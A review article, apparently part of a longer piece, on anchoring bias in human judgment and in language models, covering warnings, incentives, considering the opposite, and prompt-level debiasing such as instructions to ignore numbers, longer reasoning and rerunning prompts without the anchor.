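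With a language model, researchers can avoid part of the selection problem in a way that isn't possible with people. They can take a rationale that never mentions the number, cut it off just before the estimate, and change the anchor in the prompt from 900 to 100 without changing the rationale. Then they have the model finish the response many times with each anchor. Because the same rationale appears under both anchors, selecting rationales that omit the number can't favour either one. If the estimates still differ, the anchor is affecting them in a way that the written reasons don't show.

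If the estimates don't differ, the anchor could still have had an effect earlier, by changing which reasons the model wrote, much as the selective accessibility account proposes for people. Researchers could test for this by swapping the rationales while keeping the anchor fixed or removing it.

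## Does warning people about anchoring protect them?

Warnings do not reliably protect people from anchoring. When Wilson and colleagues warned students about it, the students still gave much higher estimates than people who saw no number, although the warnings may have weakened the effect. Asking people why the number is wrong looks more promising, but the experiments are small, and the method may push estimates too far the other way.

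### What a person needs to correct a bias

In 1994, Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke listed what people need in order to undo an unwanted influence on their judgment, such as the effect of an applicant's race on an employer's opinion of him. They must:

- be aware that their judgment is biased
- want to correct it
- know the direction and size of the bias
- have enough control over their response to make the correction.

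A warning can tell a person that an irrelevant number may bias her estimate and in which direction, and a prize can motivate her to correct for it. She can usually make the correction, since she can write down whatever estimate she likes. Telling her how much to correct is much harder, because the right amount is the difference between her estimate and the one she would have given if she had never seen the number.

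Wilson and Brekke also reviewed earlier attempts to reduce various biases by warning people. In a passage quoted by the economics site Econlib, they report that greater awareness removed the bias in some studies but led people to correct too little in others.

### Wanting to be accurate

Wilson and colleagues tested the effect of motivation in their fourth study, which offered 58 students a dinner for two as a reward for accuracy. One group could earn it by estimating the number of physicians, and the other by answering a later question. Half of each group saw an anchor.

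The anchor raised estimates strongly (r = .45), and the prize made no detectable difference to its effect. The prize also raised estimates in general, even among students who saw no anchor (r = .28). Wilson and colleagues suggest that these students thought harder and decided that their first guesses were too low. If so, the prize produced extra effort, but that effort did not detectably reduce the anchor's effect.

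The study had about 15 students in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. But Chapman and Johnson found at about the same time that paying people for accuracy didn't help either, and the much larger experiment in *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found that it had little or no benefit.

Effort can reduce anchoring when careful thought can lead to the right answer. Mussweiler and Strack (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, cite a 1983 study by Kruglanski and Freund in which people who were worried about being evaluated showed less anchoring. The participants judged the probability of combined events, which a careful person can work out from the probabilities of the separate events. Concentration alone can't supply a fact they don't know, such as the number of physicians in town.

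Accountability is another way to motivate people. Brewer and colleagues told some of the physicians in their study that a patient advocacy group would review their answers, and asked when the reviewers could contact them with questions. These physicians also had to justify their answers in writing afterwards. Accountability did not reduce the gap between estimates made after the low and high anchors. The accountable physicians put the chance of a pulmonary embolism at 21% on average after the low anchor and 54% after the high one, compared with 24% and 53% for the other physicians.

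Physicians in the accountable group were about half as likely as the others to return the survey, so those who did may have been unusual. Brewer and colleagues found no difference in age, gender or years of practice between the two groups. They also found that the threat of review made a different error worse in another part of the survey, so the physicians hadn't ignored it.

Professional experience doesn't correct for anchoring either, since anchors shifted the estimates of the trial judges in *Anchoring effect* about as much as those of law students. Waiting may not help much, because the same chapter describes an experiment in which an anchor still affected people's estimates a week after they considered it. None of this evidence comes from courses that teach people about anchoring and let them practise with feedback, which might work better than experience alone.

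### Warnings about the number

Offering people a prize doesn't make them aware that they are biased, so Wilson and colleagues gave explicit warnings in their fifth study. The participants were 408 students who knew little about the number of physicians. One group saw no anchor. Another compared the identification number with the number of physicians and received no warning. The other seven groups made the same comparison and were warned at some point.

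The simplest warning told students that a number in people's heads can influence their later answers, gave an unrelated example, and asked them to be careful not to let this happen. It didn't say whether the number would raise or lower their answers. Other warnings added that large numbers raise estimates, and some also told students that the identification number might do this. One group was falsely told that large numbers lower estimates.

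Wilson and colleagues also varied the timing. Some students read the warning before they saw the identification number, some after copying it down, and some after comparing it with the number of physicians. The last group read the warning only after giving an estimate, and could then change it. These are the exact averages in the paper's text:

| What students had read before this estimate | Average number of physicians |
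|---|---|
| No anchor and no warning | 219 |
| Anchor, no warning yet | 745 |
| False warning that large numbers lower estimates, then anchor | 641 |
| Warning that large numbers raise estimates, then anchor | 487 |
| Warning that the identification number may raise estimates, then anchor | 539 |
| Anchor, then the same warning, then the comparison | 501 |

Every anchored group gave significantly higher estimates than the group with no anchor, regardless of which warning they received or when they received it. The students who averaged 745 lowered their estimates significantly after reading the warning, but they would have had to lower their average by about 70% to match the group with no anchor.

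The warnings may still have reduced anchoring. Students who learned the correct direction before the comparison gave estimates that averaged 268 to 320 above the no-anchor group's, compared with 526 above for students who had not yet read a warning. By these averages, the warnings removed 40 to 50% of the effect. But each group had only about 45 students, so a few huge guesses could have distorted its average. When Wilson and colleagues compared the anchored groups in pairs, using the logarithms of the estimates, they found no significant differences.

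Warnings might therefore cut the effect nearly in half or hardly change it. *Anchoring effect* claims that forewarning does not diminish anchoring, but the study shows only that warnings do not eliminate it.

### Knowing the direction but not the size

Students who believed the false warning that large numbers lower estimates gave higher answers than students who had learned the correct direction. The difference was significant in a test designed for that comparison. The misled students seem to have raised their answers to make up for a downward pull that didn't exist. They probably couldn't feel the number pulling their estimates up, since that would have given them good reason to reject the warning.

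The students may just have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Wilson and colleagues think this is unlikely because the answers were anonymous. They conclude that people correct their estimates based on how much they think a number affects them. Since people usually think the effect is small, they correct too little.

Suppose a student sees 1,930, estimates 700 physicians, and then learns that large numbers raise estimates. She now knows that she should come down, but not whether she would otherwise have said 650 or 200. What remains of the bias after her correction is:

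remaining bias = amount the anchor added − amount she takes off

If the anchor added 500 and she takes off 100, her estimate is still 400 higher than it would have been without the anchor. If the anchor added only 100 and she takes off 300, her estimate is 200 lower. If she would have said 700 anyway, any correction introduces an error.

Telling a student the average size of the effect would help only partly. If the anchor added 1,000 to half the students' estimates and nothing to the rest, subtracting the average effect of 500 from every estimate would correct the group's average, but leave half the estimates 500 too high and the other half 500 too low.

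### Numbers that people think of themselves

Warnings should work better if people already know which way to adjust their estimate. In *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (2005), Epley and Gilovich claimed that warnings do work better for anchors that people generate themselves, such as 0°C when estimating the freezing point of vodka. If people deliberately adjust from such an anchor to reach their answer, a warning could make them adjust further.

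Epley and Gilovich tested warnings on 48 people at a train station in the Boston area. Warned participants moved their estimates further from anchors they had generated themselves, but not from anchors the researchers had supplied.

In *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*, Smith and Norris repeated the test with 207 students online, 195 students in a laboratory and 197 local residents. Their warning described an estate agent who thinks of the last house she valued and lets its price influence her next valuation. They then asked people not to anchor too much on the first information that came to mind, and to adjust their estimates.

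For self-generated anchors, the warning slightly increased adjustment in one sample, made no difference in another and reduced adjustment in the third. Overall, it accounted for 0.6% of the variation in how far people adjusted, which was not significant (p = .093). The three samples differed by more than chance would easily produce (p = .001), but the theory does not explain why a warning would help one group and hurt another. For supplied anchors, the warning had no detectable effect, and the samples did not differ.

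Later replications have not supported the claim either. In *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, Röseler, Bögler and colleagues report three more replications, with 657 people in total, that found no evidence that warnings change the effect of either kind of anchor. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a failed 2021 replication by Kroworsch and colleagues, who concluded that their results were evidence against the claim.

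One reason may be that people who know which way to adjust still don't know how far. Someone who starts from 0°C and reaches an estimate of −10°C can respond to the warning by lowering it to −15°C, but she still won't know whether that is far enough.

People may not know which way to adjust from a supplied anchor either. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) re-examined the division between supplied and self-generated anchors. Their results suggested that people do try to adjust from supplied anchors, but that uncertainty about the direction makes this hard to detect. If someone isn't sure whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 2,000 miles, trying harder could move her estimate either way. Across many such people, these movements could cancel out.

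### Arguing against the anchor

Mussweiler and Strack tested a remedy called considering the opposite, in which people list reasons why the anchor is wrong. This gives people something new to think about, whereas prizes, accountability and warnings only encourage them to be careful. The remedy is based on selective accessibility, the theory that an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. If the theory is right, thinking of facts that don't fit should weaken the anchor's effect.

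In their first study, an experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 60 mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years of experience. He said that his girlfriend had dented the car and that he wasn't sure it was worth repairing. He told some experts he thought it should sell for about 2,800 German marks and told others 5,000. He asked whether this was too high or too low, then asked for their own estimate. Before half of the experts gave their estimates, he also told them that a friend had called the price too high (or too low) and asked them for arguments against that price.

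| | After 2,800 marks | After 5,000 marks | Gap | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons requested | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 | 0.47 |
| Reasons against the price | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 | 0.16 |

Listing reasons reduced the gap by two thirds, from about 1.6 standard deviations to about 0.5. The reduction was statistically significant, though each group had only 15 experts.

Mussweiler and Strack considered whether politeness could explain the result. A mechanic might not want to insult a customer by valuing his car far below the customer's figure, and the friend's remark would make that easier. They reply that the experts also moved up from the low price, which would hardly offend a car's owner. Experts who thought of more objections to the high price also tended to give lower estimates, though this link was just short of significance (r = −.39), and there was no clear link for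 the low price.

But some of the reduction may come from the friend's remark rather than from listing reasons. The experts who listed reasons had heard two conflicting opinions about the price, the owner's and his friend's, while the others had heard only the owner's. A better comparison would have told everyone the friend's opinion and asked only half of them for reasons.

The second study avoided this problem and used anchors that Mussweiler and Strack described as random. In it, 31 students judged whether the chance that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election was above or below 20% or 80%, and then estimated it. They also answered a pair of questions about the chance that Oskar Lafontaine would become a candidate. Some students first listed three reasons why these things would happen, some listed three reasons why they wouldn't, and some listed none. The table gives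 their average estimates in standard deviations above or below the average for each question.

| | After 20% | After 80% |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons | −0.39 | +0.37 |
| Three reasons why it would happen | +0.12 | +0.89 |
| Three reasons why it wouldn't | −0.67 | −0.26 |

The reasons moved students' estimates in the expected direction after both anchors. When students listed the same kind of reasons after both anchors, the reasons did not significantly change the gap between the two sets of estimates. Mussweiler and Strack conclude that anchors and reasons have separate effects that add together.

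Considering the opposite means arguing for a low chance after seeing 80% and for a high chance after seeing 20%. Students who did this averaged −0.26 after seeing 80% and +0.12 after seeing 20%, so those who saw the higher number gave lower estimates. With about ten students in each group, this reversal could be random variation. But if the effects of the anchor and the reasons add, three reasons can easily push an estimate further than the anchor did.

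The amount of argument may matter. Mussweiler and Strack describe an earlier experiment in which Chapman and Johnson used the last two digits of people's social security numbers as an anchor for the chance that a Republican would win the next presidential election. People who listed a single reason against the anchor showed no significant anchoring, but the effect remained among those who listed a reason that fitted the anchor or no reason.

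Mussweiler and Strack think the advantage of considering the opposite is that people don't need to know the direction or size of the bias. But the correction may not match the size of the bias, because it depends on how many opposing reasons people can think of and how convincing those reasons are. The car experts thought of an average of 2.7 objections to the high price but only 1.3 to the low one.

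Considering the opposite might work even if the selective accessibility theory is wrong, as several failed tests suggest it is, because new reasons should affect an estimate however the anchor works. For the same reason, the method can change the estimates of people whom the anchor never influenced. Mussweiler and Strack acknowledge that it can then make an accurate judgment worse.

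## What do debiasing instructions achieve with language models?

Debiasing instructions have so far done little to reduce anchoring in language models. Telling a model to ignore a number usually leaves most of the number's effect in place, and asking it to reason step by step has sometimes made the effect larger. The most reliable remedy is to leave the number out of the prompt or run the model again without it. Neither is possible with a person who has already seen the number.

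### Orders to ignore the number

In some of the earliest tests, reported in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun tried four instructions on GPT-4 and GPT-4o: work step by step, state your principles before answering, ignore the anchor, or reflect on your reasoning and correct it. The 12 test questions each came with a forecast from a supposed expert, because these forecasts had shifted the models' answers most. One question asked for the temperature in Ottawa during a beer festival, with a forecast of either 60°F or 76°F. For the instruction to ignore the anchor, Lou and Sun told the models that the hints contained an expert's answer and added "please ignore it when you are answering the question".

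Lou and Sun found no significant improvement from any of the four. Their published averages, each from 30 runs, make it possible to work out an anchoring index for every question. These are the means over the 12 questions:

| Instruction | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Work step by step | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| State principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ignore the expert's answer | 0.89 | 0.88 |
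| Reflect and correct | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The two largest increases for GPT-4o come almost entirely from a few questions, so they are weak evidence that the instructions did harm. But there is no sign that the instructions usefully helped either. On one question, the two forecasts were 8 units apart, and even after each model was told to ignore them, its average answers were also exactly 8 units apart.

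An expert's forecast is informative, so a model with no instruction may be right to follow it. That justification no longer applies when the model is told to ignore the forecast. However, the same prompt also included instructions to base the guess on the information provided and to set out principles first, so the instruction to ignore the forecast was muddled.

Lou and Sun also tried giving GPT-4 both forecasts at once. For the Ottawa question, its average answer was 68.5°F, against 68°F with no forecast. This worked on the eight questions where the two forecasts lay on either side of the answer GPT-4 gave without them, but not on the other four. On one of those, GPT-4 answered 6 without a forecast and 10 with both. Anyone choosing a second number to balance the first has to know roughly what the model would have answered without either, and could just use that answer.

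*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* contains a more precise test, though on only one text. GPT-4.1 scored a summary from 0 to 5, with either no earlier score in the prompt or one of 1, 2, 3 or 3.9. One added instruction was to analyze each scoring criterion separately before giving the score. Another was a warning that included the words "Disregard any prior scores, attempt numbers, or revision metadata". Each average score comes from at least 100 calls.

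| Added instruction | Mark with no earlier mark shown | Mark with one shown | Difference (95% interval) | Rise in mark per extra point in the earlier mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 (−0.46 to −0.40) | 0.27 |
| Analyse step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 (−0.70 to −0.57) | 0.51 |
| Disregard earlier marks | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 (−0.48 to −0.44) | −0.01 |

Neither instruction reduced the difference, which is the study's main measure. The last column is closer to an anchoring index, because it shows how much the mark moves with the number. On that measure, the warning reduced anchoring, while step-by-step analysis nearly doubled it.

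Both results can be true because, with the warning, GPT-4.1 gave about the same mark whether the earlier one was 1 or 3.9, but still marked the text lower than when it saw no earlier mark. The added lines also called the text a revision, which may have lowered the mark. Every earlier mark was below the pass mark of 4, so the model may have responded to the earlier fail. The intervals only cover variation between repeated calls, so they don't show how the warning would work on other texts.

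The warning also raised the mark from 4.25 to 4.50 when there was no earlier mark to disregard. A researcher who looked only at the anchored marks would see a rise from 3.82 to 4.04 and might conclude that the warning had undone half the anchoring effect. To avoid this mistake, researchers need to add the same instruction to the unanchored prompt.

The same warning worked better on a task with labels instead of numbers. GPT-4.1 checked 219 messages for compliance, and a wrong earlier label reduced its accuracy by 7.8 percentage points. With the warning, the estimated loss was zero (95% interval from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6).

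### Caution, second attempts and independent criteria

Huang and colleagues tried a wider range of remedies on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Three remedies were simple additions to the conversation: an instruction to "think cautiously", a relevant background fact, and a request to rethink the answer and give a more accurate one.

The fourth remedy, Anti-DP, gives the model up to 128 tokens to set its own criteria before it answers again. Its prompt includes the question "How would I assess this if no reference value is provided?" The researchers also fine-tuned the models on unbiased conversations and tried DoLa, a method that chooses each token by comparing an earlier layer's predictions with those of the final layer. The table shows the percentage of questions that counted as anchored.

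| Remedy | Llama, two-step | Llama, unrelated number | Qwen, two-step | Qwen, unrelated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 29.0 | 43.3 | 35.0 |
| Think cautiously | 38.3 | 34.3 | 46.7 | 37.5 |
| Background fact | 43.3 | 62.2 | 38.3 | 42.5 |
| Rethink the answer | 36.7 | 41.0 | 55.0 | 37.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 38.3 | 25.0 | 43.3 | 27.5 |
| DoLa, lower layers | 36.7 | 38.9 | 43.3 | 35.0 |
| DoLa, higher layers | 38.3 | 38.9 | 40.0 | 35.0 |
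| Own criteria first | 19.0 | 33.3 | 34.5 | 50.0 |

The best result came from telling Llama to set criteria first, which halved the share of two-step questions on which it was anchored. Huang and colleagues report no uncertainty estimates for these changes. If we treat the questions as a random sample, the rough 95% interval for Llama's fall is 3 to 35 percentage points. For Qwen, the interval runs from a fall of 26 points to a rise of 9. Llama's fall is the largest of 14 changes on the two-step questions, so some of it is probably due to chance.

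The debiasing instruction did not help with unrelated numbers, which are the clearer case of an irrelevant anchor. The anchored share rose in both models, from 35% to 50% in Qwen. Some of that rise may come from the measure, which ignores whether answers move toward or away from the anchor. A model that writes more before answering may give more varied answers, and the measure could count that variation as anchoring.

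Asking for a second attempt may fail because the first answer stays in the conversation. If the anchor has already shifted that answer, both numbers can bias the second attempt in the same direction. Adding background facts can distort the measurement of anchoring. To help with a question about plastic waste, a prompt stated that the UK has about 27.8 million households, which should change a sensible estimate. If the unanchored prompts lacked this fact, the measure would count the resulting improvement as anchoring.

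Fine-tuning lowered the share of unrelated-number questions that showed anchoring in both models, but did not change the share for two-step questions. The effect on new questions may be larger than reported, because Huang and colleagues reused the original results for the questions they had used in training.

### Longer reasoning

If an anchor works by supplying a quick answer, more thought might weaken it. Kraishan tested this in October 2026 with seven models from four families, comparing reasoning models with their non-reasoning versions or closest relatives. The test used 30 scenarios from the collection by Malberg and colleagues, with five for anchoring and five for each of five other biases. The models answered on a scale of 7 or 11 options, ten times per scenario in each condition. The score for anchoring was:

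score = (average option with the anchor − average option without it) / (number of options − 1)

Kraishan reverses the sign where necessary so that a positive score always means movement towards the anchor. The score ranges from −1 to 1, but it isn't an anchoring index because it doesn't account for how far away the anchor was.

Kraishan requested thinking limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, then recorded how many tokens the models actually used. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437, 575 and 620 tokens at the three higher limits, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 at each of them. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3's thinking version couldn't switch off their reasoning and often exceeded the 1,024-token limit. The study therefore doesn't establish what effect 8,192 tokens of thought would have.

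Anchoring appeared in all seven models, with an average score of 0.163 (95% interval 0.111 to 0.215), or a shift of about one and a half options on an 11-point scale. The score did not reliably rise or fall with the number of tokens used, though a test with five scenarios could easily miss a moderate trend.

Kraishan also found that reasoning models were no less biased than their non-reasoning counterparts. Their bias score was 0.031 higher, with an interval from −0.010 to 0.074. But this comparison pools all six biases and ignores the direction of each shift, and for most of the biases other than anchoring, the models shifted in the opposite direction from people. Kraishan doesn't report the comparison for anchoring alone. Of the seven models, Qwen3's thinking version had the lowest anchoring score, 0.11, and the non-reasoning version of Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest, 0.20.

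Those two scores are consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that reasoning models were less anchored, so the studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. But Huang and colleagues couldn't isolate the effect of reasoning, and Takenami and colleagues' price negotiations gave mixed results. A fair test would compare the same model with reasoning on and off, using many more anchoring questions.

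### Restating the number

In another condition, Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The anchoring score fell in all five scenarios, by an average of 0.015, which is about a tenth of the original effect. On an 11-point scale, that is about a seventh of one step.

The result is only suggestive. With five scenarios, the p-value was .057, and the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 0.031 to a rise of 0.001. Kraishan also gives a narrower interval that excludes zero, but calculates it by treating repeated results from the same five scenarios as separate evidence. Anchoring fell in five of the seven models and rose in DeepSeek-V3.

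Kraishan contrasts restating the numbers with longer reasoning, which didn't reliably reduce anchoring. But the effect of restating wasn't statistically significant either, and the study doesn't test whether one works better than the other. The unanchored prompts also didn't include the instruction to restate numbers, so the instruction might have changed the answers for a reason unrelated to the anchor, just as the warning to GPT-4.1 raised its marks when there was nothing to disregard.

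When a model restates a number, it does not admit that the number influenced its answer, especially if it was told to restate it. Even if restating the number reduces anchoring, the model's reasons may be no more informative about what shaped its answer.

### Asking for several estimates

People sometimes get closer to the truth by making several guesses and averaging them. Jhang tried a version of this, asking for five estimates in one reply, each with a weight for how likely it was to be right. The weights added up to 1, and the final estimate was the weighted average. With random numbers as anchors, the average index changed in opposite directions in two models:

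| Model | One direct answer | Five weighted estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Qwen3-8B's direct answers were more than twice as high with the high anchor as with the low one. After five estimates, its answers were typically about 32% higher with the high anchor. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap rose from about 3% to 17%. Jhang preregistered no test of either change and treats both as descriptive.

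Asking for five estimates could reduce anchoring in one model and increase it in another. Suppose the anchors are 450 and 200. A model that copies the anchor answers 450 and 200, an index of 1. Asked for five estimates, it has to add other values, and if these lie between the anchors, its two averages move closer together and the index falls. A model that recalls the true value, 300, and gives it every time has an index of 0. Asked for five estimates, it needs alternatives and may take one from the prompt. If it puts a weight of 0.8 on 300 and 0.2 on the anchor, its averages are 330 and 280, and its index rises to 0.20. Jhang's data don't show whether either model tested did this.

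The preregistered test on Claude Sonnet 5.5 found no significant change. Sonnet's direct answers had shown little anchoring to begin with, so there was little to remove. Asking for weights as well as candidates may also reduce accuracy. In later experiments on probability problems without anchors, it raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points on one kind of problem and 2.05 on another.

Jhang also tried changing the answer scale in an exploratory test with four problems. When GPT-4o-mini gave several estimates from 0 to 100, those after a high anchor were 3.27 percentage points above those after a low one. On a scale from 0 to 13, the gap was 0.87 points. Four problems are too few to recommend the change, but a proper test would be easy to run.

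### Removing the number

All of these remedies leave the number in the prompt. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared telling a model to ignore information with withholding it. One experiment concerned race and gender in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and the other concerned which side of a dispute the user was on, so neither tested numeric anchors.

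The first experiment used 65 scenarios, each written in one version that gave no race or gender and eight versions that did. The model's answer to the first version is its blind answer. The table shows how far, on average, the model's other answers were from its blind answer under each instruction, calculated from the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no".

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
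| Race and gender given, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Told to ignore them | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Asked how it would decide if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Also given a version without them, and told to use only that | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved both models' answers further from their blind answers, even though some of the average gaps between groups shrank. The instruction in the third row resembles Huang and colleagues' most successful remedy, which includes the question of how the model would judge without a reference value. The result in the fourth row suggests that adding a clean copy of the question isn't enough if the original is still in the conversation.

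Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool 24% of the time and Qwen used it 30% of the time, but their prompts sometimes revealed the person's gender through a pronoun. When the researchers supplied the fresh copy's answer themselves, both models mostly adopted it, and their decisions came closer to the blind ones than they had with no instruction.

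The same procedure should work for anchors, because a model in a new conversation without the number is in the same state as if it had never seen the number. A person can't return to that state. The best she can do is ask a colleague who hasn't seen the number, but the colleague knows different things and might have given a different estimate anyway.

A person warned about anchoring still doesn't know how much to correct their estimate. With a language model, a user can rerun the prompt without the irrelevant number and compare the two answers to find the size of the correction. The user doesn't need to apply that correction to the first answer, because the second is already an estimate made without the number.

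The new conversation has to exclude any saved memory, summary of the earlier discussion or previous answer, though, because these could bring the anchor's influence back in. In a question about whether there are more or fewer than 900 lighthouses, the whole comparison has to be removed, because deleting only the number would leave a broken sentence.

Someone also has to decide which numbers are irrelevant, because a listing price or an earlier mark may contain useful information, and deleting it could make the estimate worse. When a number may be useful, the user can first get an estimate without it, then show the model the number and ask how much the estimate should change. The second answer may still give the number too much weight, but the user can see how much the estimate changed and question the model's reasons.

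For automated marking, *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* recommends leaving irrelevant earlier marks out of the prompt where possible. The study doesn't test this as a separate remedy, because its baseline is a prompt without them.

### Which remedies have support on current models

There is no good evidence that any debiasing instruction works on current models. Of the remedies covered here, only the request for several estimates has a published test on leading developers' models from the second half of 2026, and it had no confirmed benefit on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Most of the other results come from GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and small open models. Kraishan tested newer models, but the one promising result was a reduction of a tenth in the anchoring effect, measured on five scenarios.

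Removing an irrelevant number doesn't depend on such tests, because a number that isn't in the prompt can't influence any model's answer. Researchers haven't measured how reliably users, or the models themselves, can identify which numbers to remove.

Debiasing instructions could still help when removing the irrelevant numbers is impractical, such as in a long document full of figures. Researchers would have to test this with questions that current models can't answer from memory.
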